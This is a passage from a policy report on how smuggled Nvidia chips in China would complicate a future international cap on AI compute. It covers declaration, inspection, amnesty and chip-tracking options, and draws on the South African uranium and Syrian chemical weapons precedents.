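The assumption that the chips are in one place is less certain. Sixty-six thousand H100s would fill 8,250 servers at the usual eight chips per server. The nearly 400 servers that The New York Times found in loan filings were spread across three places, and many dealers handle only a few dozen chips at a time. If most of the smuggled stock is this scattered, nobody could use it for one large run without buying it up and moving it.

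The Supermicro case suggests the opposite. Servers worth $510 million allegedly reached China within a few weeks. At the average price in that case, they would contain about 29,000 H100e, so a few months at that pace could have supplied the whole cluster. Their destinations are not public, but American investigators may know them, because the US Department of Justice says the defendants' encrypted messages discussed where in China the servers were to go.

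## Whether uncounted chips would undermine a promise to cap compute

Uncounted chips would seriously weaken a promise by China to limit its total computing power. They would matter much less if the promise covered only very large data centers or training runs. The question is hypothetical for now, because China does not appear to have publicly offered any such limit.

### What China has offered so far

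China's official texts on AI call for more computing power and wider access to it. Neither the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, nor the government's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 proposes a cap on compute. The initiative asserts every country's equal right to develop AI and opposes blocs that hold others back. The action plan calls for faster construction of data centers and computing infrastructure.

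China took the same position in its 2026 diplomacy. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) describes a speech in Shanghai on July 17 in which Xi offered to help other countries develop AI and to promote Chinese open-source models. Days later, China submitted a position paper on cyberspace to a UN body. The state-run Global Times presented the paper as a call for equal "AI sovereignty," as Tao and Sun reported in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026).

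In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, urged Washington to keep restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's Foreign Ministry responded by calling for cooperation and warning against fear-mongering and confrontation (ChinaTechNews, *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI*, 2026). Lim interprets the response as a demand for an equal say in setting international AI standards (*China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, 2026).

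Some reports make the Chinese position sound closer to arms control than it is. ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026) has a headline about Beijing demanding UN controls, but the article covers a newspaper commentary by Liao Fan, who directs an institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Liao wants regulation centered on the UN and also criticizes countries that restrict access to computing hardware.

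The closest thing to a restriction is a set of export controls that China proposed on October 16, 2026. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some for computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would limit what leaves China but not what it builds at home. China and the United States also agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but keeping that promise doesn't require counting hardware.

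Beijing would have an obvious objection to a cap that froze each country's stock. Epoch AI estimates that China had roughly a twelfth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, even counting smuggled chips, and a freeze at that level would be hard to reconcile with an equal right to develop AI.

### From a missing record to a suspected violation

The case that uncounted chips would undermine a cap has four steps:

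1. A cap needs a complete baseline declaration.
2. A government that never recorded its smuggled chips cannot declare them all.
3. Other governments have their own estimates and will take a shortfall for cheating.
4. Undeclared chips escape inspection, so a company could use them for a banned training run without Beijing's knowledge, or Beijing could use them itself.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. They expect the suspicion in the third step to be mutual, with Washington and Beijing each assuming the other is hiding chips, and they warn that this "could undermine the whole agreement."

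Outside estimates are too loose to settle such a dispute. Scher and colleagues put the number of H100s smuggled into China at 100,000 to 1 million, and Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips implies a total Chinese stock of 1.5 million to 2.8 million H100e. If China declared 1.5 million, it could be declaring everything or leaving out up to 1.3 million. An honest declaration could also look false. If smugglers had brought in 290,000, the low end of Epoch AI's range, and China declared them all, American officials who believed the central estimate of 660,000 would think 370,000 were missing.

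The four steps do not hold equally well for every kind of cap.

| Step | Stock cap | Site cap | Training-run cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline must be complete | Yes, down to small holdings | Only for large sites | Only for clusters that could contribute to a banned run |
| China could not supply it | Holds | Mostly fails, because large sites are hard to overlook | Depends on how low the limit is |
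| A gap looks like cheating | Holds | Fails for scattered chips | Fails for scattered chips, unless someone could network them |
| Hidden chips make a violation possible | Having them can itself break the cap | Only if someone gathers them | Only if someone gathers or networks them |

Even under a stock cap, a country's incentive to declare its chips depends on how the parties set the number. A country gains by declaring too little if the ceiling is fixed in advance, such as at 2 million H100e each, but by declaring everything it has if each country is frozen at its declared stock. Under a freeze, if China declared 1.2 million H100e and left out the smuggled chips, it would have to stay at 1.2 million, and the other 660,000 would be illegal. If it found and declared them first, it could keep them all. Beijing might then search hard for smuggled chips, and the other parties would also have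 to worry about it declaring more than it had.

### How small a training run matters

The idea of accepting some uncounted chips goes back to the start of the literature on verification. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could examine a random sample of chips and detect a banned run. By then companies had sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and Shavit doubted that governments could locate them all. He concluded that, because of these chips, inspectors could reliably detect only training runs above a certain size.

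For China, that limit could be high. In the worst case, if all the smuggled chips were linked in one efficient network, a cap would have to permit runs of about 2 × 10^27 operations, twenty times California's threshold. The realistic limit depends on how many chips someone could gather without being noticed.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that finding hidden chips would be the first task to fail as the limit fell. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) draws about 10 megawatts and has large cooling equipment that satellites can usually pick out. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100e fit in a shipping container.

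Scher and colleagues calculate that 100 H100e would need 117 days to perform 10^24 operations, the most their draft would allow in one training run. The table scales up that figure and shows it next to Koopmanschap and Barten's findings.

| Limit on one training run | Cluster that reaches it in 117 days | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 100 H100e | Almost nothing distinctive |
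| 10^25 | 1,000 H100e | Ordinary commercial cooling |
| 10^26 | 10,000 H100e | Large cooling equipment, usually visible to satellites |
| 10^27 | 100,000 H100e | A site that is difficult to conceal |

These cluster sizes assume fast 8-bit arithmetic. At the slower rate of 400 trillion useful operations a second, each cluster would need to be about two and a half times as large.

A limit of 10^26 or more could work despite many scattered gray-market chips, but under a limit of 10^24, a single dealer's stock would matter. The draft treaty takes the strict approach and requires governments to declare any cluster above 16 H100e. One server with eight B200s, at about 20 H100e, would exceed that.

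The 10-megawatt figure rests on thin evidence, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from one piece of open research, in which software for recognizing data centers found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an operator could hide even a 100,000 H100e training run under the sea, though only in demanding conditions.

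Inspectors could probably search for most smuggled chips by more ordinary methods. The known ones are in ordinary data centers and universities, whose owners have had no reason to hide the buildings. A satellite can locate a building but cannot detect smuggled chips in the servers inside, so inspectors would need to go in.

Distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, is a more serious problem for caps that ignore small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each. Each would draw about 6 megawatts, and together they could do the work of a single cluster of 100,000. If this cost 30% more than using a single site, a government could easily afford it.

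*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that distributing a training run takes more hardware, which makes a registry covering most chips hard to evade. But a developer could combine registered chips with older unregistered ones, so it would not need enough unregistered chips to train a model on those alone. Suppose a company declares a run of 8 × 10^25 operations. Using 10,000 hidden H100s as well for 90 days would add about 3 × 10^25 and push the run past 10^26, while the records for the registered chips would still look correct.

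### Agreed margins of error

Negotiators could accept that no declaration will be perfect and treat small gaps as errors. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider some imprecision unavoidable, since sampling methods may not be able to tell a small violation from statistical noise. When a finding is ambiguous, they suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, and move on to focused investigations, temporary shutdowns of clusters or partial penalties only if necessary.

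Setting the permitted error as a percentage would be dangerous, though. Five percent of China's estimated 1.86 million H100e is 93,000, enough for nearly three simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 operations each. The permitted error would also grow with the national stock. Scher and colleagues judge the risk by the number of unmonitored chips, not their share.

The margin could instead be an absolute number based on what the missing chips could do, like the benchmark nuclear inspectors use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb. For a limit of 10^26 operations, the equivalent would be about 33,000 H100e, enough to finish such a run in 90 days. Epoch AI's range for the smuggled stock is about 40 times as wide as that. Diplomats could write the margin into an agreement,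 but today's outside estimates are too imprecise to check whether China had kept within it.

### Inspections that do not rely on Beijing's word

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several methods that require little or no help from the country under suspicion: satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. It also describes a way to evade each one. A state could get around customs data analysis by using older chips or making its own, and the smuggled chips already in China would count as older chips under any future agreement.

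Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers, because few factories make advanced chips and most data centers have nothing to do with AI. That works for future production, but they know of no central tracking of the millions of chips already in use, and finding those would depend on owners' reports, intelligence and whistleblowers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adapts nuclear methods to chips, including accounting and inspections for undeclared ones, and judges the combined system plausibly reliable. Baker and colleagues write that existing chips "would be a challenge," though inspectors could perhaps verify the owners and locations of many of them after the fact.

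Investigators still have many chips to trace. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are attributed to China without a named owner. Investigators could probably trace some of these, but knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal which building it is in.

Random inspections can make up for some missing information. If a country has *N* possible sites and *k* of them hide chips, the chance that *n* random inspections miss them all is roughly:

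*(1 − n/N)^k*

In a hypothetical case where 20 of 10,000 possible sites hide chips, inspectors would have to visit about 1,400 sites to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If the same chips were spread over 100 sites, about 300 visits would be enough. Spreading the chips out makes each site harder to detect from outside but gives inspectors more sites to find. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) uses the same 95% standard to estimate how many American industrial sites inspectors would have to visit to catch a covert network, counting only sites that use enough electricity to hide the computers' consumption.

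Smuggled chips are in one respect easier for inspectors to uncover than a secret government project. Baker and colleagues observe that a state can limit a violation to a few trusted people, which makes whistleblowers and interviews less useful. But a commercial gray market involves brokers, drivers, repair shops and lenders whom the state did not choose for their discretion, and an amnesty might persuade some of them to talk.

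The draft treaty gives governments 120 days to submit a register of every cluster above 16 H100e, with locations and, where available, serial numbers. But its search schedule reaches clusters of more than 100 H100e on day 100 and those between 16 and 100 only in the second year. Many gray-market holdings would be in the smaller group, so even a government that followed the schedule could miss the 120-day deadline. If the treaty treated every late entry as a violation, it would create the suspicion it is meant to prevent.

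### Whether the chips will age out

Uncounted chips could become less of a problem as they age. Shavit expected unmonitored chips to matter less as newer ones became faster, and smuggled A100s are already several generations old. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* aims to find covert sites within two years because covert hardware loses value as technology advances.

The failure of smuggled chips over time helps only if a cap is meant to restrain the most advanced models of the day. If it is meant to keep anyone from reaching a particular dangerous ability, better training methods counteract the loss of chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If half of the 660,000 smuggled H100e failed within three years while methods kept improving at that rate, the remaining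 330,000 could train a model that would have required about 9 million at the start.

The draft treaty tries to stop this by restricting research into better training methods as well as hardware, but the research limits would be much harder to verify than a chip count. The smuggled chips are also getting newer, and the B300s among them will be useful for years.

### South Africa's uranium, 1991 to 1993

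Arms control has dealt with incomplete histories before. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs under apartheid and had begun a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ended the program in early 1990. Workers dismantled the weapons and melted down their uranium. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA its first inventory of nuclear material that October.

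The inspectors had to decide whether the inventory was complete, which was harder than checking that the listed items existed. South Africa had produced its weapons uranium at a pilot plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, and had kept the plant's operating records. Those records made an independent calculation possible. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant concentrates it in the product and leaves depleted uranium behind, but does not create or destroy it, so the amounts have to balance:

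*uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium*

If 100 tonnes of natural uranium went into an enrichment plant, it contained about 700 kilograms of uranium-235. If the depleted uranium still held 300 kilograms, the enriched product should contain about 400. If the plant declared only 300, about 100 kilograms would be unaccounted for.

The first calculations left an apparent discrepancy, which the IAEA reported in 1992. South Africa gave inspectors more records and access to closed facilities, and further work brought the figures closer together. On March 24, 1993, de Klerk told parliament about the six bombs, which the country had not previously acknowledged. The IAEA then extended its investigation to the weapons program and reported that September that it had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete.

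South Africa declared its uranium about 17 months before it admitted what the uranium had been for, and officials destroyed much of the weapon program's paperwork. Its uranium inventory was still credible because the plant's records and the depleted uranium supported it. A similar approach could work for chips that China's security service helped to smuggle, as long as inspectors had some other way to check the total.

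### Syria's chemical weapons after 2013

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. In October it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, along with 41 facilities at 23 sites. International teams removed the last of the declared chemicals in June 2014, and contractors finished destroying them in January 2016.

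The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, doubted Syria's declaration early on and set up a team in April 2014 to resolve the gaps. Syria then added items it had left out, including a facility for making the poison ricin. Inspectors also found traces of nerve agents at places where there should have been none according to the declaration. By 2021 Syria had amended its declaration at least 17 times.

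On April 4, 2017, more than a year after Syria's entire declared stockpile of chemical weapons had been destroyed, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. By late 2024, the OPCW's team had raised 26 issues about Syria's declaration and resolved seven. After the Assad government fell that December, the organization said there might be more than 100 further sites to examine.

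Some records may have been lost in the war. Lost records could explain a missing building or a wrong quantity, but not sarin attacks by a government that claimed to have given up all its sarin.

### Telling an honest gap from a false statement

South Africa's and Syria's figures both needed more work after the first declaration, so the number of corrections does not separate the two cases. Each new set of records brought South Africa's declaration closer to the physical evidence. In Syria, new evidence kept revealing further gaps, and the government often amended its declaration after inspectors had found or asked about something. South Africa had also shut its program down, while Syria went on using the weapons.

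China's position would differ from both. Those governments ran their own weapons programs, so they could hardly claim not to know what they had made. Private brokers brought most of the smuggled chips into China, so Chinese officials could honestly be unaware of where they went. Baker and colleagues suggest a test of whether a government shares the blame for a company's violation. A government should usually discover a violation before foreign inspectors do, so it probably was not involved if it reports the company, and it may have been if it stays silent. The test would be unfair to a government that had only just started counting, but would become fairer with each year of the agreement.

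Chips are also harder for inspectors to detect than uranium or nerve agents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, while chips give off no comparable signal. Sarin breaks down into chemicals that can show up in samples years later. If someone removes a rack of H100s from a building, inspectors may find an oversized power supply and old electricity bills, which are much weaker evidence.

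Chips are easier to count than South Africa's nuclear material in one respect. They are separate objects, usually with serial numbers, and Nvidia and the server makers have records of what they produced and sold. Inspectors needed production records that South Africa itself held, whereas companies outside China hold the records for smuggled Nvidia chips. Washington could therefore estimate how many chips are missing from the rest of the world without Beijing's help. The estimate would be only as good as the count in every other country, and false buyers, switched labels and rebuilt boards would all add errors. Counting Chinese-made chips would require separate records from Chinese factories.

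Beijing could make an honest gap in its count more believable by admitting it at the start. Its first declaration could list the chips officials had found, give a range for the rest, and set dates for updates. If China then raised its own figure before anyone challenged it, other governments would have some reason to attribute the remaining gap to ignorance. They would probably suspect concealment if China claimed its first total was complete and corrected it only after outsiders found more chips.

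## How China could count the chips afterwards, and at what cost

If Beijing decided to count its smuggled chips, it could probably find most of them within a year or two. Reading a chip's model and serial number takes minutes. Most of the time would go into working out which server rooms to inspect, because the paperwork for these chips is often missing or wrong and some owners would rather stay unnoticed.

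### What one entry needs

When a chip is bought through normal channels, its invoice and warranty supply most of its ledger entry. Each part of an entry can be wrong if nobody kept track of the chip when it arrived.

| Part of the entry | Where to get it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The chip's own software | Repair shops rebuild boards with more memory than the factory version |
| Serial number | The label and the chip's software | Someone has switched the label or moved the processor to another board |
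| Owner | Contracts, invoices and loan filings | The buyer is a shell company, or the user only rents |
| Site | The data center's records or a visit | The papers give an office address |
| Date | The day someone last checked the chip | Import papers give a false date or none |

Labels are the least reliable source, as the relabeled replicas in the Supermicro case suggest. A false label would not fool an inspector who switched on the server and read its serial number electronically.

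Nvidia's driver software reports one identifying number for the board and another for the processor on it, and a Chinese ledger should record both. If a technician moves a working processor from a dead board to a good one, a ledger that lists only board numbers could show two chips when only one works.

Owners can be hard to identify even when the sale was legal. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes approved buyers with empty offices and unknown addresses. Northwestern Polytechnical University, the military-linked buyer of two H200s, also rented Nvidia processors from Chinese companies under five contracts in 2026. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that the suppliers were little known and that the records contained little information about where the processors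 came from. An entry should therefore name whoever runs the building as well as the legal owner. Inspectors can still use rental contracts to find out which suppliers to ask.

For a cap, the important date is when someone last saw the chip. The arrival date mainly helps show whether someone broke US rules, and owners would be more willing to fill in a form that left it out.

### An order to declare

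China's cabinet, the State Council, could order companies, universities and government bodies to report their AI chips by a fixed date. A form that asked only about smuggled chips would get few replies. The form should ask about every accelerator, whatever its origin, and about the processor inside each server, since some "domestic" Chinese servers contain American processors.

Data center operators and lenders should file as well as owners, because operators know which servers they house and lenders know which ones they accepted as security. If all of them have to report separately, an owner who doesn't report a server risks that the operator will. Officials can use serial numbers to remove duplicates.

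Large operators could probably produce their lists quickly, since they already run software that monitors every chip. Someone would have to count boxed and broken chips by hand. Scher and Thiergart point out that it is easy to show that chips are not running, for instance by stacking them on a table instead of in server racks. But a boxed chip can go back into a rack, so the ledger should include it too.

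### Import and tax records

Officials could next look for owners who had not replied. The Financial Times reported that customs had let chips in as long as importers paid the duties, so many smuggled servers should appear in customs records. Some officers were already checking old declarations in 2025. Even a declaration that lists the goods only as a "server" includes their value. An ordinary server costs tens of thousands of yuan, while one with eight B200s cost at least 3 million in mid-2025. A search for servers worth more than a million yuan each would produce a list of likely importers, though it would miss goods whose value the importer had understated.

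The importer is often not the present owner, and tax invoices could help trace the sales in between. China charges 13% value-added tax on most goods, and a business can deduct the tax it paid on a purchase if it has a valid invoice from the seller. On a server that costs 3 million yuan including tax, the deduction is worth about 345,000 yuan. That would have given many gray-market buyers a reason to insist on an invoice, which names both parties. Nobody seems to have published evidence on how often dealers issued invoices or how honestly they described the goods.

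*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international registry whose entries inspectors would compare with factory output, customs and shipping documents, and purchase data from large cloud companies. For a smuggled chip, the sales records outside China usually end with a false buyer in another country. Chinese officials would have to trace the chip back from inside China, unless Nvidia or the US government gave them the serial numbers of missing servers.

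### Electricity and known sites

The smuggled chips use too little electricity to show up in China's national total. Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100e, which would draw about 660 megawatts at roughly 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100e. China uses more than 1.1 million megawatts on average, so the chips would account for about 0.06% of its use.

Individual electricity meters are more useful. AI servers often run day and night, and a building that uses a lot of power at a steady rate stands out from an office or a shop. State-owned companies run the grid, so Beijing could get the readings without asking the owners.

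Meters can also test a declaration. Suppose a university reports 20 servers. At about 10 kilowatts each, plus a third for cooling, they would need around 270 kilowatts. If the server building draws a steady 800 kilowatts, something else is running there. The extra load could be smuggled H100s or, equally, Huawei chips or ordinary computers, and someone would have to go and look. A room with one or two undeclared servers would not stand out.

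At large declared sites, inspectors could measure more closely. Baker and colleagues propose sensors that log the power the AI chips draw. Inspectors might catch an operator secretly running extra work if its chips used more power than the declared work needed, or if that work ran unusually slowly.

Planning and purchasing documents would supply more addresses. The roughly 150 Chinese records that Reuters reviewed in November 2026 describe data centers designed around H100s, H200s and H800s. But some of these sites would turn out not to have the chips. Developers at one site in Gansu, a northwestern province, expected thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, and it is unclear whether any arrived, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026).

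The same article cites a market estimate that Nvidia still supplied 34% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. If declarations from that period showed a far smaller Nvidia share, officials would have reason to suspect that owners were not declaring all their Nvidia chips.

### Inspections, and why finding costs more than counting

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 466,000 individual chips into China through 2025, with a range of 211,000 to 1.1 million. (The 660,000 figure is in H100 equivalents.) At eight chips per server, 466,000 chips fill about 58,000 servers. If 50 teams each checked 100 servers a day, they would finish in about 12 days:

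*58,250 servers ÷ (50 teams × 100 servers a day) ≈ 12 days*

Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, the job would take only 27 days. But this assumes that the teams know where to go and that the servers are in large groups.

Suppose each site has ten servers and a team can visit one site a day. The number of visits depends on how good the addresses are. The shares in this table are invented.

| Quality of the addresses | Visits needed | Working days for 50 teams |
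|---|---|---|
| All correct | 5,825 | 117 |
| Half correct | 11,650 | 233 |
| One in ten correct | 58,250 | 1,165 |

In the last row the search takes well over four years, a hundred times as long as the count. At an assumed $2,000 per team per day, the count would cost about $1.2 million and the search about $117 million. China could easily afford either. The chips are worth nearly $12 billion at $25,000 each. China could also finish sooner by sending 250 teams, but better records would save just as much time, since raising the share of correct addresses from a tenth to a half cuts the work by four-fifths.

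Checking what owners have declared is much easier. If inspectors pick 300 declared servers at random and all of them match their declarations, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the declared servers are wrong. If 1% were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Fifty teams could do this in about a week. Even a perfect result would not show how many servers went undeclared.

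### Estimating what both lists miss

Officials could estimate the number of chips the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked. For chips, declarations could serve as the first catch and inspections as the second.

Suppose that owners declare 400,000 chips. Inspectors, who choose their sites without looking at the declarations, find 150,000 chips, and the serial numbers show that 100,000 of these are also on the declared list. Two-thirds of the chips they found were therefore declared. If that holds for chips in general, the 400,000 are two-thirds of the total:

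*total ≈ 400,000 × 150,000 ÷ 100,000 = 600,000*

The two lists together contain 450,000 different chips (400,000 + 150,000 − 100,000), so about 150,000 are still missing.

The method assumes that inspectors are as likely to find an undeclared chip as a declared one. With smuggled hardware they probably aren't, because an owner who ignores the order to declare is also likely to keep servers away from inspectors. If owners kept another 200,000 chips off both lists, the estimate would still be 600,000, but the true total would be 800,000, with 350,000 missing.

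Switched labels cause the opposite error. If 20,000 of the 100,000 matches fail because someone changed the serial numbers, officials will see only 80,000 matches and estimate a total of 750,000.

A third list can help show whether owners are avoiding both of the others. In the example, if the estimate of 600,000 chips is right, the first two lists together contain 75% of them (450,000). Officials could check how many of the servers in the central bank's loan registry appear on at least one of those two lists. If only half do, the estimate is too low. A share close to 75% would be less informative, because an owner who registered a server to get a loan was probably not trying very hard to hide it.

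### Keeping up with resale and repair

A count starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished. If a fifth of the chips move to a new owner or site each year and people fail to report a quarter of those moves, 5% of the entries become wrong every year. After three years, about 14% would be wrong.

Chip registration could work like car registration. The registered holder of a chip could stay responsible for it until the buyer confirmed the transfer, which would give sellers a reason to report sales even if buyers preferred not to. Repair shops would need to report which processor they had moved to which board, and to hand in or destroy dead processors. Many of these shops operate informally, so their reports would probably be the weakest part of the system.

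For large clusters, Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-proof server enclosures, which would make it harder to reassemble chips into a secret cluster. The enclosures make sense for a data center with thousands of chips, but hardly for a dealer who sells a few dozen a month.

### Amnesty from Beijing and from Washington

Owners will declare more chips if they don't expect punishment. Beijing can forgive offenses under Chinese law, such as misdescribing a server at customs or evading import tax, and promise to let owners keep their chips. But it can't protect them from Washington, which could respond to a company's declaration of smuggled chips by putting the company on the Entity List or refusing it export licenses.

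American penalties can be heavy. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, over illegal shipments to China worth $126 million, according to Fortune (2026). A data center in Shenzhen with no American assets might ignore such a fine, but losing its foreign suppliers would harm it.

The threat varies greatly between owners. Northwestern Polytechnical is already on the Entity List, so it has little left to lose from further US action. A large internet company that holds US licenses could lose far more than its smuggled chips are worth.

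An invented example shows why forgiveness from Beijing might not be enough. A company has 1,000 undeclared chips worth $25 million. It estimates that if it declares them, there is a 20% chance that Washington finds out and imposes sanctions costing it $100 million, an expected loss of $20 million. If it hides them, it estimates a 30% chance that Chinese inspectors find and confiscate them, an expected loss of $7.5 million. So it hides them, despite Beijing's forgiveness. If an American promise cut the chance of sanctions to 5%, the expected loss from declaring would fall to $5 million, and the company would declare the chips.

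Beijing could get the same result on its own with harsher penalties. If it confiscated hidden chips and added a fine of twice their value, the expected loss from hiding would rise to $22.5 million. But it would have to threaten companies it wants to succeed, over a trade it tolerated for years.

Washington could limit its promise to people who hold chips in China and keep prosecuting the exporters and brokers who supplied them. In return it would get a more complete baseline. Many in Congress would still see this as a reward for smuggling, and lawmakers have been pushing for stricter enforcement. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a whistleblower program for chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). Unless Congress made an exception, an employee who helped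 prepare a company's declaration could report the same chips to the US government.

Chinese companies would also have to believe the promise would last. After Washington's reversals on the H20, a letter from the Commerce Department might not reassure them much. A treaty or an act of Congress would be harder to reverse.

China could reduce the need for trust by handing over a ledger that lists each chip under a code instead of its serial number. A computer would generate the code from the serial number and a secret key, so the same chip would always get the same code, but nobody without the key could recover the number. Inspectors could then check a chip on site and confirm that its code appears in the ledger exactly once. Without a secret key, anyone with Nvidia's sales records could compute the code for every serial number and look for matches. But the key would also prevent the United States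 from checking the ledger against those records, which are one of the few sources of evidence that China doesn't control.

An amnesty could encourage smuggling if dealers and buyers expected it. To reduce that risk, the two governments could limit the amnesty to chips made before a certain date. Nvidia's production records would show when it made each chip, and they are harder to fake than import papers.

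Beijing could also use the amnesty to reward companies for declaring their chips, by letting them keep running those chips and banning the use of undeclared ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a similar condition for countries, which may keep using AI chips as long as inspectors can verify that the use is permitted, and must otherwise switch them off.

### Chips that report where they are

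Chips that transmitted their location would make much of this search unnecessary, and Nvidia has software that provides some of this information. Its Fleet Intelligence service, announced in December 2025, monitors the condition of processors and lists them by site. The customer has to install a small program that sends readings to Nvidia's cloud.

The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia's location check uses the time a chip takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel there and back. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a chip in Shenzhen couldn't appear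 to be next to a server in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 2,500 kilometers away. The method is too coarse for a ledger, though, because it might confirm a chip's region or city but not its building, and it would have difficulty distinguishing Shenzhen from Hong Kong.

The check also needs proof that the reply comes from the right chip, since another machine in the right place could answer instead. Nvidia provides this through attestation, in which the processor signs its readings with a certificate stored on the device. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It can list H100s and H200s but not attest them, and it does not support the A100, so it would help least with the oldest smuggled chips.

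The US Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported chips. In mid-November 2026, senators were considering it and two other chip bills for the annual defense bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose location signals or periodic audits. Rehman criticizes audits because owners who expected a visit could move their chips beforehand.

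The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the US government $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

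The act would do little to help count the chips already in China. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country, and a dealer in Shenzhen who sells a smuggled server is unlikely to comply. If the act passed in December 2026 and the department used the full year, checks would begin at the end of 2027 and could keep the gap from growing after that. The act would also let the department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants this record to be mandatory, partly because it could help verify a later treaty.

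Beijing has objected to tracking from the start. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 (Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025)). The regulator's statement cited American experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature (translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*). Two weeks later, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put trackers in some chip shipments. A Xinhua commentary accused Washington of "the instincts of a surveillance empire" (Reuters' *China Calls US a 'Surveillance Empire' on Chip-Shipment Tracking* (2025)).

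Nvidia responds that its processors have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors, and that its monitoring software is optional and cannot change how a chip works. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, overstates the bill's protections when it claims that kill switches are forbidden. The passage it quotes says only that the bill must not be read as requiring one. Foster also plans a stricter bill under which a processor would need a verified license before it could connect, which a Chinese official could reasonably see as a switch under American control.

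China could avoid some of these risks by running the checks itself. Nvidia has published the code of its monitoring program, and Chinese engineers could probably adapt it to report to a server in Beijing. Attestation would still depend on Nvidia's certificates, and other governments would want proof that Beijing had not altered the results. A server run jointly by both sides might satisfy them. Even then, the software would find only the chips whose owners installed it, and the owners most determined to hide their chips would not install it.

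### How long it would take and how much it would find

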